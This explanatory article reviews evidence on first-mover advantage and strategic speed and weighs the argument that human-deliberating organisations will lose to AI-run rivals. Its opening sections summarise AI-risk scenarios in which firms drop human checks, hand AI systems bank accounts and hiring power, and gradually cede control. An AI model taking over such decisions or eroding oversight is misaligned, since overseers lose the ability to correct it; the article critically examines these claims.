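# First-mover advantage and the value of strategic speed: the evidence, and what it implies for human deliberation against AI-run rivals

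## What is the argument that slow human deliberation loses?

First-mover advantage is the gain in market share, profit or survival that a firm gets from entering a new market early. The firm that sells the first commercial product in that market is called the first mover, or pioneer. Management researchers have studied pioneers for about four decades, and the record of these firms is mixed. Researchers have also studied the related question of whether organisations that make strategic decisions quickly do better than slower ones.

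In the 2020s some writers on AI risk began to use the idea of first-mover advantage to predict that firms and states where people still deliberate over strategy will lose to AI-run rivals. In an AI-run firm or state, AI systems make the strategic choices without a human deciding each one. People may take months to agree on a strategy that an AI system might choose in minutes. If the side that acts sooner wins, competition will push people out of strategy even if no one wants that.

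### How its holders put the claim

The AI researcher Andrew Critch told an early version of the argument as a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He imagined software that recommends business decisions so well that managers let it run their staff. Companies that do not automate their decisions "begin to fall behind", while the more automated ones finish work faster, handle more deals and negotiate more inventively. In one variant, the same happens among countries, and those with strict rules either loosen them or lose significance. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale AI risks, returned to the story and described the companies as a closed "production web" with no commercial reason left to protect human well-being.

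Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety made the argument most bluntly in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He told a story, which he called speculative and far from certain, in which AI systems start by handling emails and eventually make decisions now reserved for chief executives and politicians. Human overseers check the output carefully at first. After months or years in which nothing needs correcting, firms drop the checks for efficiency, and later they give the systems access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. If the systems are good at this work, he writes, "companies and countries that resist or barter with these trends will simply be outcompeted".

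*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks co-wrote, puts more weight on speed. It argues that those who refuse to let AI guide their decisions are "outpaced", and that once AI-managed operations set the pace, everyone else needs more AI to keep up. A modern army without the technology likewise "would be outmatched". In this account, people give power away in small steps that each save some time or money, without anyone seizing it.

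The business version of the argument is more concrete. In *Why CEOs Need to Prepare for AI-Only Rivals*, an article from the consultancy BCG, Lukic, Kataeva and colleagues (2025) asked executives to imagine an insurer with no employees that charges half the usual premium and settles claims in minutes. Such a firm could set strategy "weekly, not annually", using continuous simulations to test pricing and marketing tactics. Its AI chief executive's decisions would take effect across the company at once, and it could copy a competitor's innovation almost immediately. These are forecasts, as no AI-only firm existed when the article appeared in October 2025, and Lukic and colleagues did not know whether one was five or fifteen years away. They advised incumbents to adopt AI heavily, build on human strengths and sell services to the newcomers, and did not conclude that firms with human staff are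 finished.

Official and academic assessments make a milder form of the claim. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. It notes that competition can lead companies and governments to delegate more than they would otherwise choose. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) still used that category in October 2026. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the wider family of scenarios, often called gradual disempowerment, for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI.

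### The five steps

None of these writers sets the reasoning out as a chain, but it needs five links:

1. AI-run rivals reach strategic decisions sooner than organisations in which people deliberate.
2. Sooner decisions produce earlier moves in the market or on the battlefield.
3. Earlier moves bring an advantage.
4. The advantage lasts, and it is large enough to put the slower side at a decisive disadvantage: a loss of position from which it cannot recover, so that the rival displaces it.
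5. The slower side cannot catch up while humans still decide its strategy.

The conclusion depends on all five steps. If each step has an 80% chance of holding given the earlier ones, the chance that all five hold is about 33%. The steps also require quite different evidence, which is one reason a single finding about pioneers or fast executives cannot settle the question.

To test whether AI-run rivals decide faster, we need to know how long organisations take to make a strategic choice, and how much of that time they spend thinking rather than waiting for data or for other people's consent. Raw computing speed is a poor substitute for this evidence. Hendrycks notes that microprocessors run a million to a billion times faster than neurons, and calculates that at the lower figure an AI would have the equivalent of 11 days for every second of a conversation. *Superintelligence Strategy*, in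 a passage on automated research, supposes a system that works at 100 times human pace. Forty hours of deliberation would take 24 minutes at 100 times human pace, and about a seventh of a second at a million times. The two estimates differ by a factor of ten thousand, and the larger one compares components rather than decisions. Direct observation is more useful. *Relic* (2026), in which people supervised an organisation of AI agents and answered the questions that needed human judgement, is an early example.

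**Earlier moves.** This step depends on how much of the total delay is deliberation, because factories, hiring, shipping and permits also take time between a decision and its effect. Lukic and colleagues expect AI-only firms to appear first in software, algorithmic trading and digital marketing, where little of the work is physical. Law can impose delays too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, gives the example of drug companies, which compete to reach the market early but must pass extensive safety tests before they can sell a drug. A company that chose its next drug project faster would still have to wait for those tests.

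One step in the argument is that moving early gives an advantage. The most direct evidence on this comes from management studies that compare pioneers with later entrants. These studies have two problems. Strong firms may be the ones able to enter early, so their strength rather than their timing may explain their success (selection). Researchers who look back at a market also tend to find the pioneers that lasted, because the failures have dropped out of the data (survivorship bias).

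Testing whether speed brings **a lasting and decisive advantage** requires evidence over long periods on how often leaders lose their lead and how often laggards disappear. For states, the comparable evidence is the history of wars and new weapons. The strongest claim comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, which suggests that if a state fully automated its AI research, so that each generation of systems built the next, its first-mover advantage might last for years "or indefinitely". That argument depends on the lead being self-reinforcing, unlike the lead from an ordinary product launch.

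One claim is that people cannot catch up with AI-run rivals while staying in control. This depends on whether they can hand over analysis and execution and still choose the direction. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which keeping a "human in the loop" is "dynamically unstable" because, as AI execution grows faster and more complex, people without technical help can no longer check it. But the model is about verifying work, and a board can choose which market to enter without verifying every action that follows. The paper also proposes tools that would let experts spot an AI system drifting from its purpose without a full check, so even by its own account the instability could be remedied.

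### What "faster" and "winning" can mean

Order of entry doesn't show how long a head start was. A firm that enters a market a day before its rival and one that enters five years before are both first, but one would hardly expect them to benefit equally. The argument about AI is mainly about the length of the head start, because quicker deliberation lets a firm move days or months sooner.

How much a firm gains by deciding faster depends on how long it then takes to carry out the decision and learn the result. Together, these three steps make up one strategy cycle. If two rivals notice an opportunity on the same day and build at the same pace, the faster decider's head start is the difference between their decision times, so it can't exceed the time the slower one spends deciding. Suppose a manufacturer deliberates for 3 months, builds for 18 and needs 9 more to see how the product sells.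 A rival that decides instantly gets a 3-month head start, and over ten years it completes about 4.4 cycles to the manufacturer's 4. Now suppose an online retailer debates a price for three days, changes it at once and sees the effect within a day. A rival that decides instantly completes four cycles for each of the retailer's. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a firm whose results take a year to arrive would gain little from setting strategy weekly.

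BCG's picture involves three kinds of speed. Setting strategy weekly requires decision speed, which is measured by the time from first considering a choice to committing to it. The instant roll-out across a network of agents is implementation speed, and copying a competitor's innovation is response speed. Response speed complicates the case for moving first. A rival that can copy almost at once doesn't need to be first, because it can be a fast follower, a firm that enters soon after the pioneer and uses what the pioneer's entry has revealed. A slow human-run firm might lose to such a rival even after moving first. But if every AI-run firm can copy that quickly, their head starts over one another also shrink, and an early move is less likely to lead to a lasting advantage.

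Success also needs a careful definition, because market share, profit and survival are separate measures. A pioneer may earn little from a large market share, and a late entrant may live comfortably on a small one. The argument about AI is ultimately about survival or, for a state, about keeping its independence and its power to act. A study that finds higher market share for early entrants supports the third step, but it doesn't show whether the late entrants were ruined.

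The kind of decision also matters. Entering a market, choosing a technology and going to war are strategic choices, which are rare, costly and hard to reverse. Settling an insurance claim or closing a routine deal is operational. Many of the vivid examples in this literature are operational, including the claims settled in minutes and the deals closed quickly in Critch's story. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites another, algorithmic trading, which was widely adopted for the competitive advantage of speed before adequate circuit breakers were in place. Even the weekly "strategy" that Lukic and colleagues describe consists largely of pricing and marketing tactics. A company could automate all of these and leave its board in charge of the large choices. Hendrycks would probably reply that this division would not last, since in his story control passes to AI through many small delegations that each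 look routine. That worry is reasonable, but it is about how organisations gradually give up control, and it would need separate evidence.

### Speed, cost and judgement

AI-run rivals might win for reasons that have little to do with how quickly they decide. Hendrycks says firms will delegate because AI systems are "cheaper, more efficient, and more reliable than human labor"; his comparison of chips and neurons comes elsewhere in the paper. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) likens companies that refuse AI to a clothing company that still uses manual looms. The owner of a power loom wins through output per worker, and would still win if he made decisions slowly. BCG's insurer is ambiguous in the same way, because a firm with premiums at half the usual level would frighten its competitors however long its managers deliberated.

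One way to test whether speed explains an AI-run rival's success is to imagine it slowed to human pace, with its costs and the quality of its decisions unchanged. If it still wins, speed was not what mattered. The reason it wins affects how a human-run organisation should respond. If the rival's advantage is lower costs, the organisation could buy the same AI labour and keep its people on strategy. It could respond to a faster rival by shortening its own deliberations or pressing for rules that slow everyone. These measures would not be enough against a rival that makes better decisions, because the organisation would still rely on worse human ones.

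In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a rival of this last sort. Its advantages come from copying the best workers, merging what the copies learn and running as many of them as it can afford. Patel imagines Google spending $100 billion a year on computation for a central AI executive, which could then do millions of subjective hours of planning and compare a thousand strategies in five minutes. Such a firm deliberates far more than any human board, but in less calendar time, so its success would not be evidence that deliberation loses. Patel was 25% sure that real automated firms would work roughly this way.

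## Why can moving first help or hurt?

Entering a market early benefits a firm only if something stops later entrants from taking its customers or matching its costs. *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), a literature review by Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery, names three ways for a pioneer to gain: leading in technology, taking scarce assets before anyone else can, and making it costly for buyers to switch to another seller. The review contained no new data, but its list of mechanisms became the most widely accepted one, according to *Entry Timing Advantages*, a later survey. Lieberman and Montgomery discussed network effects in *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages* (1998) and later added them to the list.

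The handbook chapter *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012) advises readers to be suspicious of any claim about first-mover advantage that does not name a plausible mechanism. It is fair to apply the same test to the argument about AI-run rivals.

### What can make an early lead last

A pioneer with better technology keeps its lead for as long as rivals cannot use what it has learned. It may hold patents or trade secrets, or its costs may fall as it gains production experience. Samsung, for example, entered successive generations of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, before its rivals. It sold each new chip at a high price while competition was limited and invested the profits in the next generation, which renewed its lead. But Samsung first had to invest heavily to build the skills that let it enter early.

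Lead time and learning usually protect an innovation better than patents do. Lieberman and Montgomery's 1998 review reports this finding from surveys of American industry by Levin and colleagues, and later by Cohen and colleagues. But in 39 chemical industries where experience strongly reduced costs, Lieberman found that production know-how still spread enough for followers to enter late.

Scarce assets work differently, because only one firm can own the best site in a town or the richest mineral deposit. Lieberman and Montgomery count a place in customers' minds as one such asset. Denstadli and colleagues studied discount grocery chains in Trondheim, Norway, and found that early entrants kept an advantage even though the chains' stores were essentially similar. Lieberman seems to have been unsure how much such assets are worth. The handbook chapter describes positions in customers' minds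 as potentially the most important resource a pioneer can take, whereas Lieberman's encyclopedia entry *First Mover Advantage* says that taking resources early seldom gives a large advantage in practice.

Switching costs arise when buyers have trained their staff on one product, or bought software that works only with it. A later entrant then has to be better or cheaper by more than the cost of changing. Airlines create such costs deliberately with frequent-flyer programmes, since a traveller close to earning a free flight has a reason to ignore a rival's slightly cheaper ticket. Switching costs protect a pioneer only with its existing customers, so they help less in a market where most buyers have not yet bought anything.

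A product has network effects if it becomes more useful as more people use it. eBay, an early online marketplace, benefited from them because sellers prefer a site with many buyers, and buyers prefer one with many sellers. But an existing network can defeat a pioneer. The original colour television system, from CBS, could not receive black-and-white programmes, and the sets people already owned could not receive its colour broadcasts. It failed largely for that reason, and colour television took off only after RCA introduced a compatible system. Today, network effects can make a popular platform hard to attack, even for fast followers, but UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* points out that it is hard to predict what customers will want from a new kind of platform, and hard to change the platform if the prediction was wrong.

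These mechanisms need very different head starts. A company can win a patent or a building site by acting one day before its rivals. A large base of users takes months or years to build, and one extra day adds almost nothing to it. Some quick decisions trigger none of these mechanisms. If an AI-run insurer changes its prices every week, as in BCG's forecast, its competitors can change theirs the week after.

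### What followers gain

The pioneer pays for research and for teaching customers what the product is for, and followers use much of this work for free. The economist Edwin Mansfield and his co-workers measured how much followers save, using data from major firms in the north-eastern United States on 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. Competitors had already copied 34 of the products, and the innovating firms estimated what copying the other 14 would take.

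Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that imitation cost, on average, about 65% of what the innovator had spent and took about 70% of the time. If a product took three years to develop and a rival started copying it on the day it went on sale, the rival's version would appear a little over two years later.

Imitation costs varied widely around the average. For about half of the products, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% of what the original innovation cost. For about one in seven, imitation was no cheaper than innovation, often because the innovator had specialised know-how that patents don't disclose.

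Patents did not keep imitators out for long. Competitors copied 60% of the successful patented products in the sample within four years of launch. The firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of copying by a median of 11%. The figure was about 30% for prescription drugs and about 7% for electronics and machinery. (Lieberman and Montgomery's chapter applies the 65% figure to patented innovations, but Mansfield's average covers all 48 products.) Firms still kept innovating, mostly because they expected to profit even after imitators appeared.

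Mansfield's team published these results in 1981 and covered only four industries, so the exact percentages may not hold today. Imitation has become faster over the long run. Agarwal and Gort (cited by Lieberman and Montgomery) studied 46 major product innovations and found that the average time before a competitor entered fell from nearly 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for innovations of 1967–86.

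Followers also learn from the pioneer's mistakes. When a market is new, no one knows which design customers will prefer, and a pioneer may build up skills and equipment that turn out to have little value. Once most of the industry settles on one design, a later entrant can skip the experiments. Google entered internet search several years after the pioneers and came to dominate it with superior technology. Sometimes the uncertainty is about other companies' products. Adner and Kapoor found that firms that pioneered a new generation of machines for printing circuits onto chips did badly if the masks and light-sensitive coatings those machines needed still had technical problems.

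Technology or demand can also shift away from what the pioneer does well. Docutel made the first automatic teller machines. When banks began to need electronic transfers of funds, computer systems replaced its machines and the company was left out.

A pioneer could adapt to a shift like this, but many are slow to do so. Lieberman and Montgomery call this incumbent inertia. The firm may have its money tied up in old plant, fear that a new product will reduce sales of its existing one, or be inflexible. The rayon maker American Viscose, for instance, failed to recognise that polyester could replace its product. Slow deliberation probably makes inertia worse. That is a good argument for responding quickly to others, which a firm needs to do whether or not it moved first.

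Lieberman and Montgomery think the forces favouring followers are often stronger than those favouring first movers. Finding out how often requires evidence from many markets, because the list of mechanisms can't show it.

### The value of waiting

A firm that waits can benefit from learning more before it commits its money. Suppose a project has an unrecoverable cost of 100 and is equally likely to be worth 180 or 40. Its average value is 110, so investing now has an expected gain of 10.

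Now suppose the firm can wait a year and learn which outcome it faces. It then invests only in the good case, for a gain of 80. The expected gain is half of 80, or 40, which is worth about 36 today at a discount rate of 10%. So the firm should wait, even though investing at once looks profitable.

A rival makes waiting riskier. Suppose one will enter during the year and reduce the good outcome. Waiting is still better unless the rival cuts that outcome from 180 to about 122 or less, which would remove nearly three-quarters of the firm's profit in the good case. At 122, the gain in the good case is 22, half of it is 11, and 11 next year is worth 10 today, the same as investing now. If the rival might instead take the whole opportunity, the firm should still wait unless the chance of that is above about 73%.

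These results depend on how bad the bad outcome is, because waiting is valuable when it can save the firm from a large mistake. If the bad outcome were 90 instead of 40, investing now would be worth 35 and waiting about 36. A rival that reduced the good outcome from 180 to below 177 would then be enough reason to invest at once.

The general rule is to invest now only if the project's expected value exceeds its cost by at least the value of the option to wait, because investing uses up that option. In the first version of the example, the firm pays 100 and gives up an option worth 36, so a project worth 110 does not cover both. The rule comes from the economics of investment under uncertainty. McDonald and Siegel's *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) derived a formula for the value of this option and showed that the usual advice to invest whenever benefits exceed costs leaves it out.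 Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) covers the subject at book length.

Waiting has value only if the firm can postpone the investment and cannot undo it later. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, notes that both are true of most major investments, though a firm sometimes has to move quickly to keep a competitor out. He also shows that a firm can lose by waiting even without competitors. In his example, a factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year, which sells for $100. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. Building now is worth $300 and waiting a year is worth $386, so the firm should wait. But if the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because it would lose more from a year without sales than it would gain from knowing the price.

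In practice, uncertainty rarely clears up on a known date. The standard model therefore lets the project's value drift up and down at random, and the firm has to choose how high to let it rise before investing. If the value has no upward or downward trend, the answer is to wait until the project is worth β/(β − 1) times its cost, where

β = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²),

r is the discount rate and σ is the volatility, a measure of how much the value typically moves in a year. With a discount rate of 4% and volatility of 20%, β is 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. At 10% volatility the multiple is about 1.4, and at 40% it is about 3.7. The less predictable the market, the more patient the firm should be.

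### What happens when rivals race

So far the rival's behaviour has been fixed in advance, but real competitors watch each other. *Strategic investment under uncertainty* (Chevalier-Roignant, Flath and colleagues, 2010) surveys models in which each firm chooses its timing with the other in mind. In the basic model, from Dixit and Pindyck, two identical firms can each pay to enter a new market. The leader has the market to itself until the follower enters, and then they share it. Each firm would like to lead, so each plans to enter slightly before the other, and the first entry gets earlier until leading is worth no more than following.

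Suppose entry costs 100, the discount rate is 4%, volatility is 20%, and a lone firm earns twice what each firm would earn in a shared market. A firm with no rival would wait to enter until the market was worth 200 to it. With a rival, the leader enters when a permanent monopoly would be worth only about 133. Leading is then worth about 11, the same as following. If the leader had known that its rival could not enter first, it would have waited for a better moment and its position would have been worth about 22, so the race to enter halves the value of being first.

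If many AI-run firms can move equally fast, they may enter markets very early and gain little from it. A single fast firm among slow ones is in a much better position. Judging by the model, it should wait, because it can act at short notice and so can gather information for longer and still enter ahead of the others.

Adding competitors can delay the first entry. Bouis and colleagues extended the model to three firms and found that the first one enters later than it would against a single rival, because it can expect a shorter monopoly. It still enters earlier than a monopolist would. Thijssen and colleagues showed that if followers can learn from the leader's results, the contest may turn into a war of attrition, in which each firm waits for the other to go first.

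### What deliberation has to deliver

Waiting was better in the example because the firm learned something. If a year passes with no news and no better analysis, the firm faces the same gamble as before, and a gain of 10 next year is worth only about 9 today. But even imperfect information can justify waiting. If the firm gets a forecast during the year that is right 80% of the time, waiting is worth about 24. Waiting matches investing at once if the forecast is right about 59% of the time.

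Time spent deliberating is valuable only if information arrives or the analysis improves in the meantime. Some information comes only with time, such as the sales figures from a trial or the results of a competitor's launch. An AI-run rival has to wait for these too, or act without them. But when the facts are already in hand, a faster thinker can finish the analysis sooner. In the example, a firm that could work out the outcome immediately would gain 40 rather than 36. If a decision is merely waiting for the next board meeting, a human-run firm could cut the delay without deciding any worse.

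How long to deliberate also depends on how hard the decision is to reverse. A retailer that gets a price wrong can correct it the next day, so it may as well try one. A company that builds the wrong factory loses most of what it spent, so a few months of learning beforehand could easily be worth more than being first.

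## Do first movers do better on average?

On average, first movers hold larger market shares than firms that enter later. The evidence that they also earn more or survive longer is much weaker. Researchers took about twenty years to separate these findings, partly because the first large studies had no data on pioneers that had failed.

### What the early surveys found

By the late 1970s, economists had documented lasting market share advantages for first entrants in two industries, prescription drugs and cigarettes. In other markets, later entrants had quickly overtaken the pioneer. *Order of market entry* (2009), a chapter that looks back on this period, gives the examples of Reynolds in ballpoint pens, Bowmar in hand-held calculators and Royal Crown in diet cola. It was not clear which pattern was typical.

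A large database called PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategy) seemed to show clearly that first movers do better. Companies supplied data on their individual business units, and someone in each unit classified it as one of the pioneers in its market, an early follower or a late entrant. *Sources of Market Pioneer Advantage in Consumer Goods Industries* (Robinson and Fornell, 1985) compared 371 of these businesses. Pioneers had an average market share of 29%, early followers 17% and late entrants 12%.

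Other researchers found the same ordering in industrial goods. It also appeared both in concentrated industries, where a few firms make most of the sales, and in fragmented ones. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, collected the averages:

| Businesses in the PIMS data | Pioneers | Early followers | Late entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer goods (371) | 29% | 17% | 12% |
| Industrial goods (1,209) | 29% | 21% | 15% |
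| Consumer goods, concentrated industries (437) | 34% | 24% | 17% |
| Industrial goods, concentrated industries (994) | 33% | 26% | 20% |
| Consumer goods, fragmented industries (156) | 12% | 7% | 6% |
| Industrial goods, fragmented industries (293) | 14% | 10% | 8% |

A separate data set on packaged consumer goods gave similar results. *Market Share Rewards to Pioneering Brands* (Urban, Carter and colleagues, 1986) modelled the market shares of 82 brands in 24 product categories, then checked the model's predictions against 47 more brands. It estimated that the second brand to enter a category would get 71% of the pioneer's share and the third 58%. *Order of Market Entry* (Kalyanaram, Robinson and Urban, 1995) later turned this into a rule of thumb that a brand's share equals the pioneer's share divided by the square root of the brand's place in the order of entry, so the fourth brand would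 get half as much as the first.

In 1983, the trade magazine *Advertising Age* reported that 19 of the 25 brands that had led their categories in 1923 were still in first place. *First to Market, First to Fail*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, says belief in the pioneer's advantage became so strong that some authors advised firms to announce products before launching them to claim it.

There were two reasons to doubt the PIMS data. In the survey, 52% of businesses described themselves as pioneers, sometimes several in the same market. The survey also covered only existing businesses, so it missed pioneers that had closed.

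### Counting the pioneers that failed

Golder and Tellis tried to find the missing firms by reading what people had written while each market was still new. They drew on 450 articles and 125 books. Old articles can differ greatly from what people remember now. In the 1960s, for example, the financial press described Howard Johnson's as the pioneer of restaurant franchising and a fabulous success, whereas a modern reader would guess that the pioneer was McDonald's.

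Golder and Tellis studied 50 product categories, but their best-known numbers come from 36 of them. The other 14, such as soap, flour and tea, were too old for anyone to identify the first seller. In the 36 categories, 17 pioneers (47%) had failed, meaning, by the study's definition, that sales had ended under the brand name they entered with. The pioneers' average market share was 10%, and only four of them (11%) still led their category. The study uses all 50 categories for one claim, that long-lived leadership by pioneers fits only four of them. For the 14 old categories, this means only that others had been selling before the brand that came to dominate.

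These results show that survivorship bias can nearly double pioneers' apparent average market share. The 19 pioneers that survived had an average share of 19%, but including the 17 that failed, each with a share of zero, lowers the average to 10%.

That still leaves a gap between the 19% for surviving pioneers and the roughly 30% in the surveys. Golder and Tellis suspected that many firms the surveys counted as pioneers had not been first. They looked separately at "early leaders", the firms with the largest share when a market began to grow quickly. Early leaders had an average share of 28%, almost the same as the surveys' figure for pioneers, but they had entered an average of 13 years after the real pioneer. For categories that began after the Second World War, the average delay was five years.

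Researchers can easily mistake a later brand for the pioneer. Urban and colleagues treated Miller Lite as the first light beer, but Trommer's Red Letter had gone on sale 14 years earlier. *Order of market entry* calls Royal Crown the pioneer of diet cola, whereas Golder and Tellis traced the category to Kirsch's No-Cal in 1952. Golder and Tellis could identify the pioneer in 12 of the categories on the *Advertising Age* list, and only one of those pioneers, Crisco in vegetable shortening, was also the current leader. The list is good evidence that established leaders tend to last, but most of those leaders had not been first in their categories.

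Golder and Tellis took those 12 categories from a list of famously stable leaders and chose another seven because each had a widely acknowledged pioneer, so they were not picking categories where pioneers had done badly. Even in the second group of seven, two pioneers had failed and only two were in the lead.

One of the seven, copying machines, led to a dispute over what counts as a market. Golder and Tellis named 3M as the pioneer, although most people think of Xerox. 3M's Thermofax copier appeared in 1950, nine years before the Xerox machine. By 1959, *Business Week* reported, most of about 30 manufacturers of copying machines were already in the business. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox was the first firm to sell plain-paper copiers and that Golder and Tellis defined the market too broadly.

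Both descriptions of Xerox are accurate. If researchers define markets narrowly enough, every successful firm is the pioneer of something, and no evidence could count against first-mover advantage. If they define markets too broadly, they may count an entirely new product as a late entry into an old market. The choice makes little difference in this study, because counting Xerox as a pioneer would only raise the share of pioneers that lead their markets from 11% to 14%. Golder and Tellis also included five fairly narrow categories, such as light beer and liquid laundry detergent, and later entrants led all five.

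A more serious weakness is that the study doesn't compare pioneers with ordinary followers. Only 8% of early leaders failed, but those firms had already succeeded, and the comparison leaves out the followers that never did. The study covered about 500 brands in 50 categories, or roughly ten per category. A brand picked at random would then have about a one-in-ten chance of leading its category, and an average share of 10% at most. The pioneers did about the same: 11% led their categories, and their average share was 10%. This benchmark is rough, because the number of brands surely varied between categories. Still, it suggests that the study refuted the idea that pioneers usually dominate but did not show that they do worse than the typical follower.

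### Do pioneers fail more often than followers?

If pioneers and followers fail equally often, survivorship bias inflates the average market share of both groups but doesn't change which group's is larger. With a failure rate of 47%, leaving out the failures would nearly double each average. So it matters a great deal whether followers last longer than pioneers, and the studies disagree on that.

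An early study by Glazer, which Golder and Tellis describe, followed Iowa newspapers from 1836 to 1976. In markets that turned out to be successful, the first paper survived longer than the second. When Glazer included all markets, the two survived equally long, so the apparent advantage came from looking only at successful markets.

In *Is the First to Market the First to Fail?* (2002), Robinson and Min compared 167 pioneers of industrial goods with 267 early followers, a comparison that Golder and Tellis lacked. Pioneers faced more market and technological uncertainty, but their time without competitors and other first-mover advantages typically offset that risk. Kalyanaram and colleagues had earlier reviewed the research and concluded that order of entry is unrelated to long-term survival, though they listed this as an emerging result that needed more support.

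*A Systematic Assessment of First-mover Advantages* (Tsuchihashi and Hamada, 2014) found 17 statistical tests of survival in five articles. Seven favoured early entrants, five favoured later ones and five showed no significant difference. These are too few tests and articles to support a general claim in either direction.

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers count as failure. Golder and Tellis checked which brands were still on sale around 1990, and some of their categories dated from the nineteenth century. A brand that sold well for sixty years and then disappeared counts as a failure, as does one that lasted two years. So does a start-up whose founders sold it at a good price, if the buyer dropped the brand name. Lieberman and Montgomery point out that many founders want to sell this way, so a low survival rate need not mean that pioneering paid badly.

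### Why market share flatters the pioneer

Every pioneer begins with the whole market. Its share falls as others enter, but it will probably stay larger than theirs for some time, whether or not the business makes money. A study that measures success by market share is therefore biased in favour of pioneers.

VanderWerf and Mahon (1997), in *Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Research Methods on Findings of First-Mover Advantage*, gathered statistical tests from earlier studies and examined which research methods were associated with finding an advantage. Tests that used market share were much more likely to find one than tests that used profit, survival or another measure. Positive findings were also more likely when researchers picked out individual industries to study or left out any measure of competitors' strength. The data suggested that tests that avoided all the questionable practices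 would find an advantage no more often than random error would produce one.

VanderWerf and Mahon found little evidence that leaving out failed firms affected the results. Their finding seems to contradict Golder and Tellis because the two studies measured different things. VanderWerf and Mahon looked at whether a test found an advantage, while Golder and Tellis measured the size of pioneers' market shares. If followers fail about as often as pioneers, leaving out the failures can greatly inflate pioneers' shares without changing who comes out ahead.

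In Tsuchihashi and Hamada's later review of 261 tests from 31 articles, the results also depended on how performance was measured. Early entrants did significantly better in 85% of the tests of market share, 66% of the tests of profit and 41% of the tests of survival. They did significantly better in 64% of all tests, which Tsuchihashi and Hamada take as a sign that entry timing matters. Excluding the tests of market share lowers this to 54%.

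The figure for profit is still far higher than chance would produce, so it is more favourable to pioneers than VanderWerf and Mahon's conclusion. But Tsuchihashi and Hamada counted every test, including those with the weaknesses that VanderWerf and Mahon had criticised. They also counted tests from the same article separately, and gave tiny advantages the same weight as huge ones.

The advantage in market share is nonetheless real, even where copying should be easy. Richard Makadok (1998) studied money market mutual funds, an industry with very low barriers to entry and imitation. Lieberman and Montgomery report that the first fund to enter had an average share of 29.2%, the second 19.2% and the third 5.7%, and that later entrants had even smaller shares. The second fund did nearly as well as the square-root rule predicts, but the third got only about a third of its predicted share.

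Larger market shares don't necessarily bring higher profits. Cui and Lui studied 4,480 firms in about 80 Chinese industries, where foreign investors were entering a new national market with products already sold elsewhere. According to Lieberman and Montgomery, Cui and Lui found that early entrants had a small but significant advantage in market share, but found little evidence of an advantage in profit.

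### Profit over the long run

Work from 1987 and 1988, cited in *Believing in first mover advantage* (2007), suggested that the results for market share might not carry over to profit. Boulding and Christen provided the most detailed evidence in *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage* (2003), which examined profits as well as market shares in the PIMS data, the source of the original case for pioneers.

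They confirmed that customers favoured the pioneer. But pioneers also had higher costs than later entrants, and on average the extra costs outweighed the benefit, which left pioneers at a long-term profit disadvantage in both consumer and industrial goods. Pioneers earned more than later entrants for the first 12 to 14 years, depending on the sample and the measure of profit, and less after that. Some pioneers did better, including those with patent protection. The next section discusses the reasons for these differences.

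Despite this finding, a firm could sensibly choose to go first even if it expected to fall behind eventually, because investors value early profits more than late ones. Suppose a pioneer earns a fixed amount more than its rivals each year for 12 years, and then a fixed amount less each year forever. At a discount rate of 10%, pioneering is a bad investment only if the later annual shortfall is more than twice the earlier annual gain.

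The timing of the advantage varies between settings. Luo and Peng studied 96 foreign-owned manufacturers in China and found that early entrants generally had higher returns on sales and equity. But during their first three years of operation, early entrants earned little more than half the return on investment of late entrants, which is roughly the reverse of what Boulding and Christen found. Foreign companies entering China in those years were probably paying to learn how to operate there, whereas PIMS mostly describes established businesses in markets they already knew. PIMS also leaves out businesses that had closed, so Boulding and Christen's early profit advantage was measured only among survivors.

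An advantage lasting 12 to 14 years is long enough to matter for the argument about AI. But it is an average difference in profit between businesses that were all still operating, which is a much smaller effect than one side displacing the other.

### Were the pioneers stronger to begin with?

All of these comparisons face the selection problem. A company with excellent engineers may enter a market first and also succeed in it, and both could be due to the engineers. Samsung's record in memory chips is hard to interpret for this reason.

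The usual remedy is to compare firms that are alike in other respects. Golder and Tellis point out that in Robinson and Fornell's data, the pioneers' advantage disappeared once the analysis included product quality, price, advertising and promotion relative to competitors, and the number of competitors. The remaining effect of pioneering on market share was slightly negative and not statistically significant. In Urban and colleagues' data, the advantage shrank but did not disappear. A model with only order of entry implied that the second brand would get about 66% of the pioneer's share. Adding advertising and the product's positioning raised this to just over 70%.

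Such adjustments are hard to interpret. If pioneers had better products because they were better firms, the analysis is right to remove the effect of quality. But a firm may have a better product because it entered first and had longer to improve it, in which case removing the effect of quality hides part of the advantage of moving early.

*Are Market Pioneers Intrinsically Stronger Than Later Entrants* (Robinson, Fornell and Sullivan, 1992) compared two explanations of which firms enter a market first. One is that pioneering is desirable for every firm, so those with the best skills and resources choose to do it. The other is that a market rewards different skills as it develops, so firms good at invention enter first and firms good at, say, large-scale production enter later. The second explanation fitted better, since pioneers had different strengths from later entrants but not greater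 ones overall. Pioneers' advantage in market share is therefore less likely to be due entirely to their being better firms. The finding also means that studies comparing pioneers with followers are comparing different kinds of firm.

Boulding and Christen tried to address this statistically by treating the order of entry as the firms' choice when they estimated its effect, and they found strong support for doing so. In earlier studies that took the order of entry as given, some of the effect attributed to timing may therefore have come from the firms themselves.

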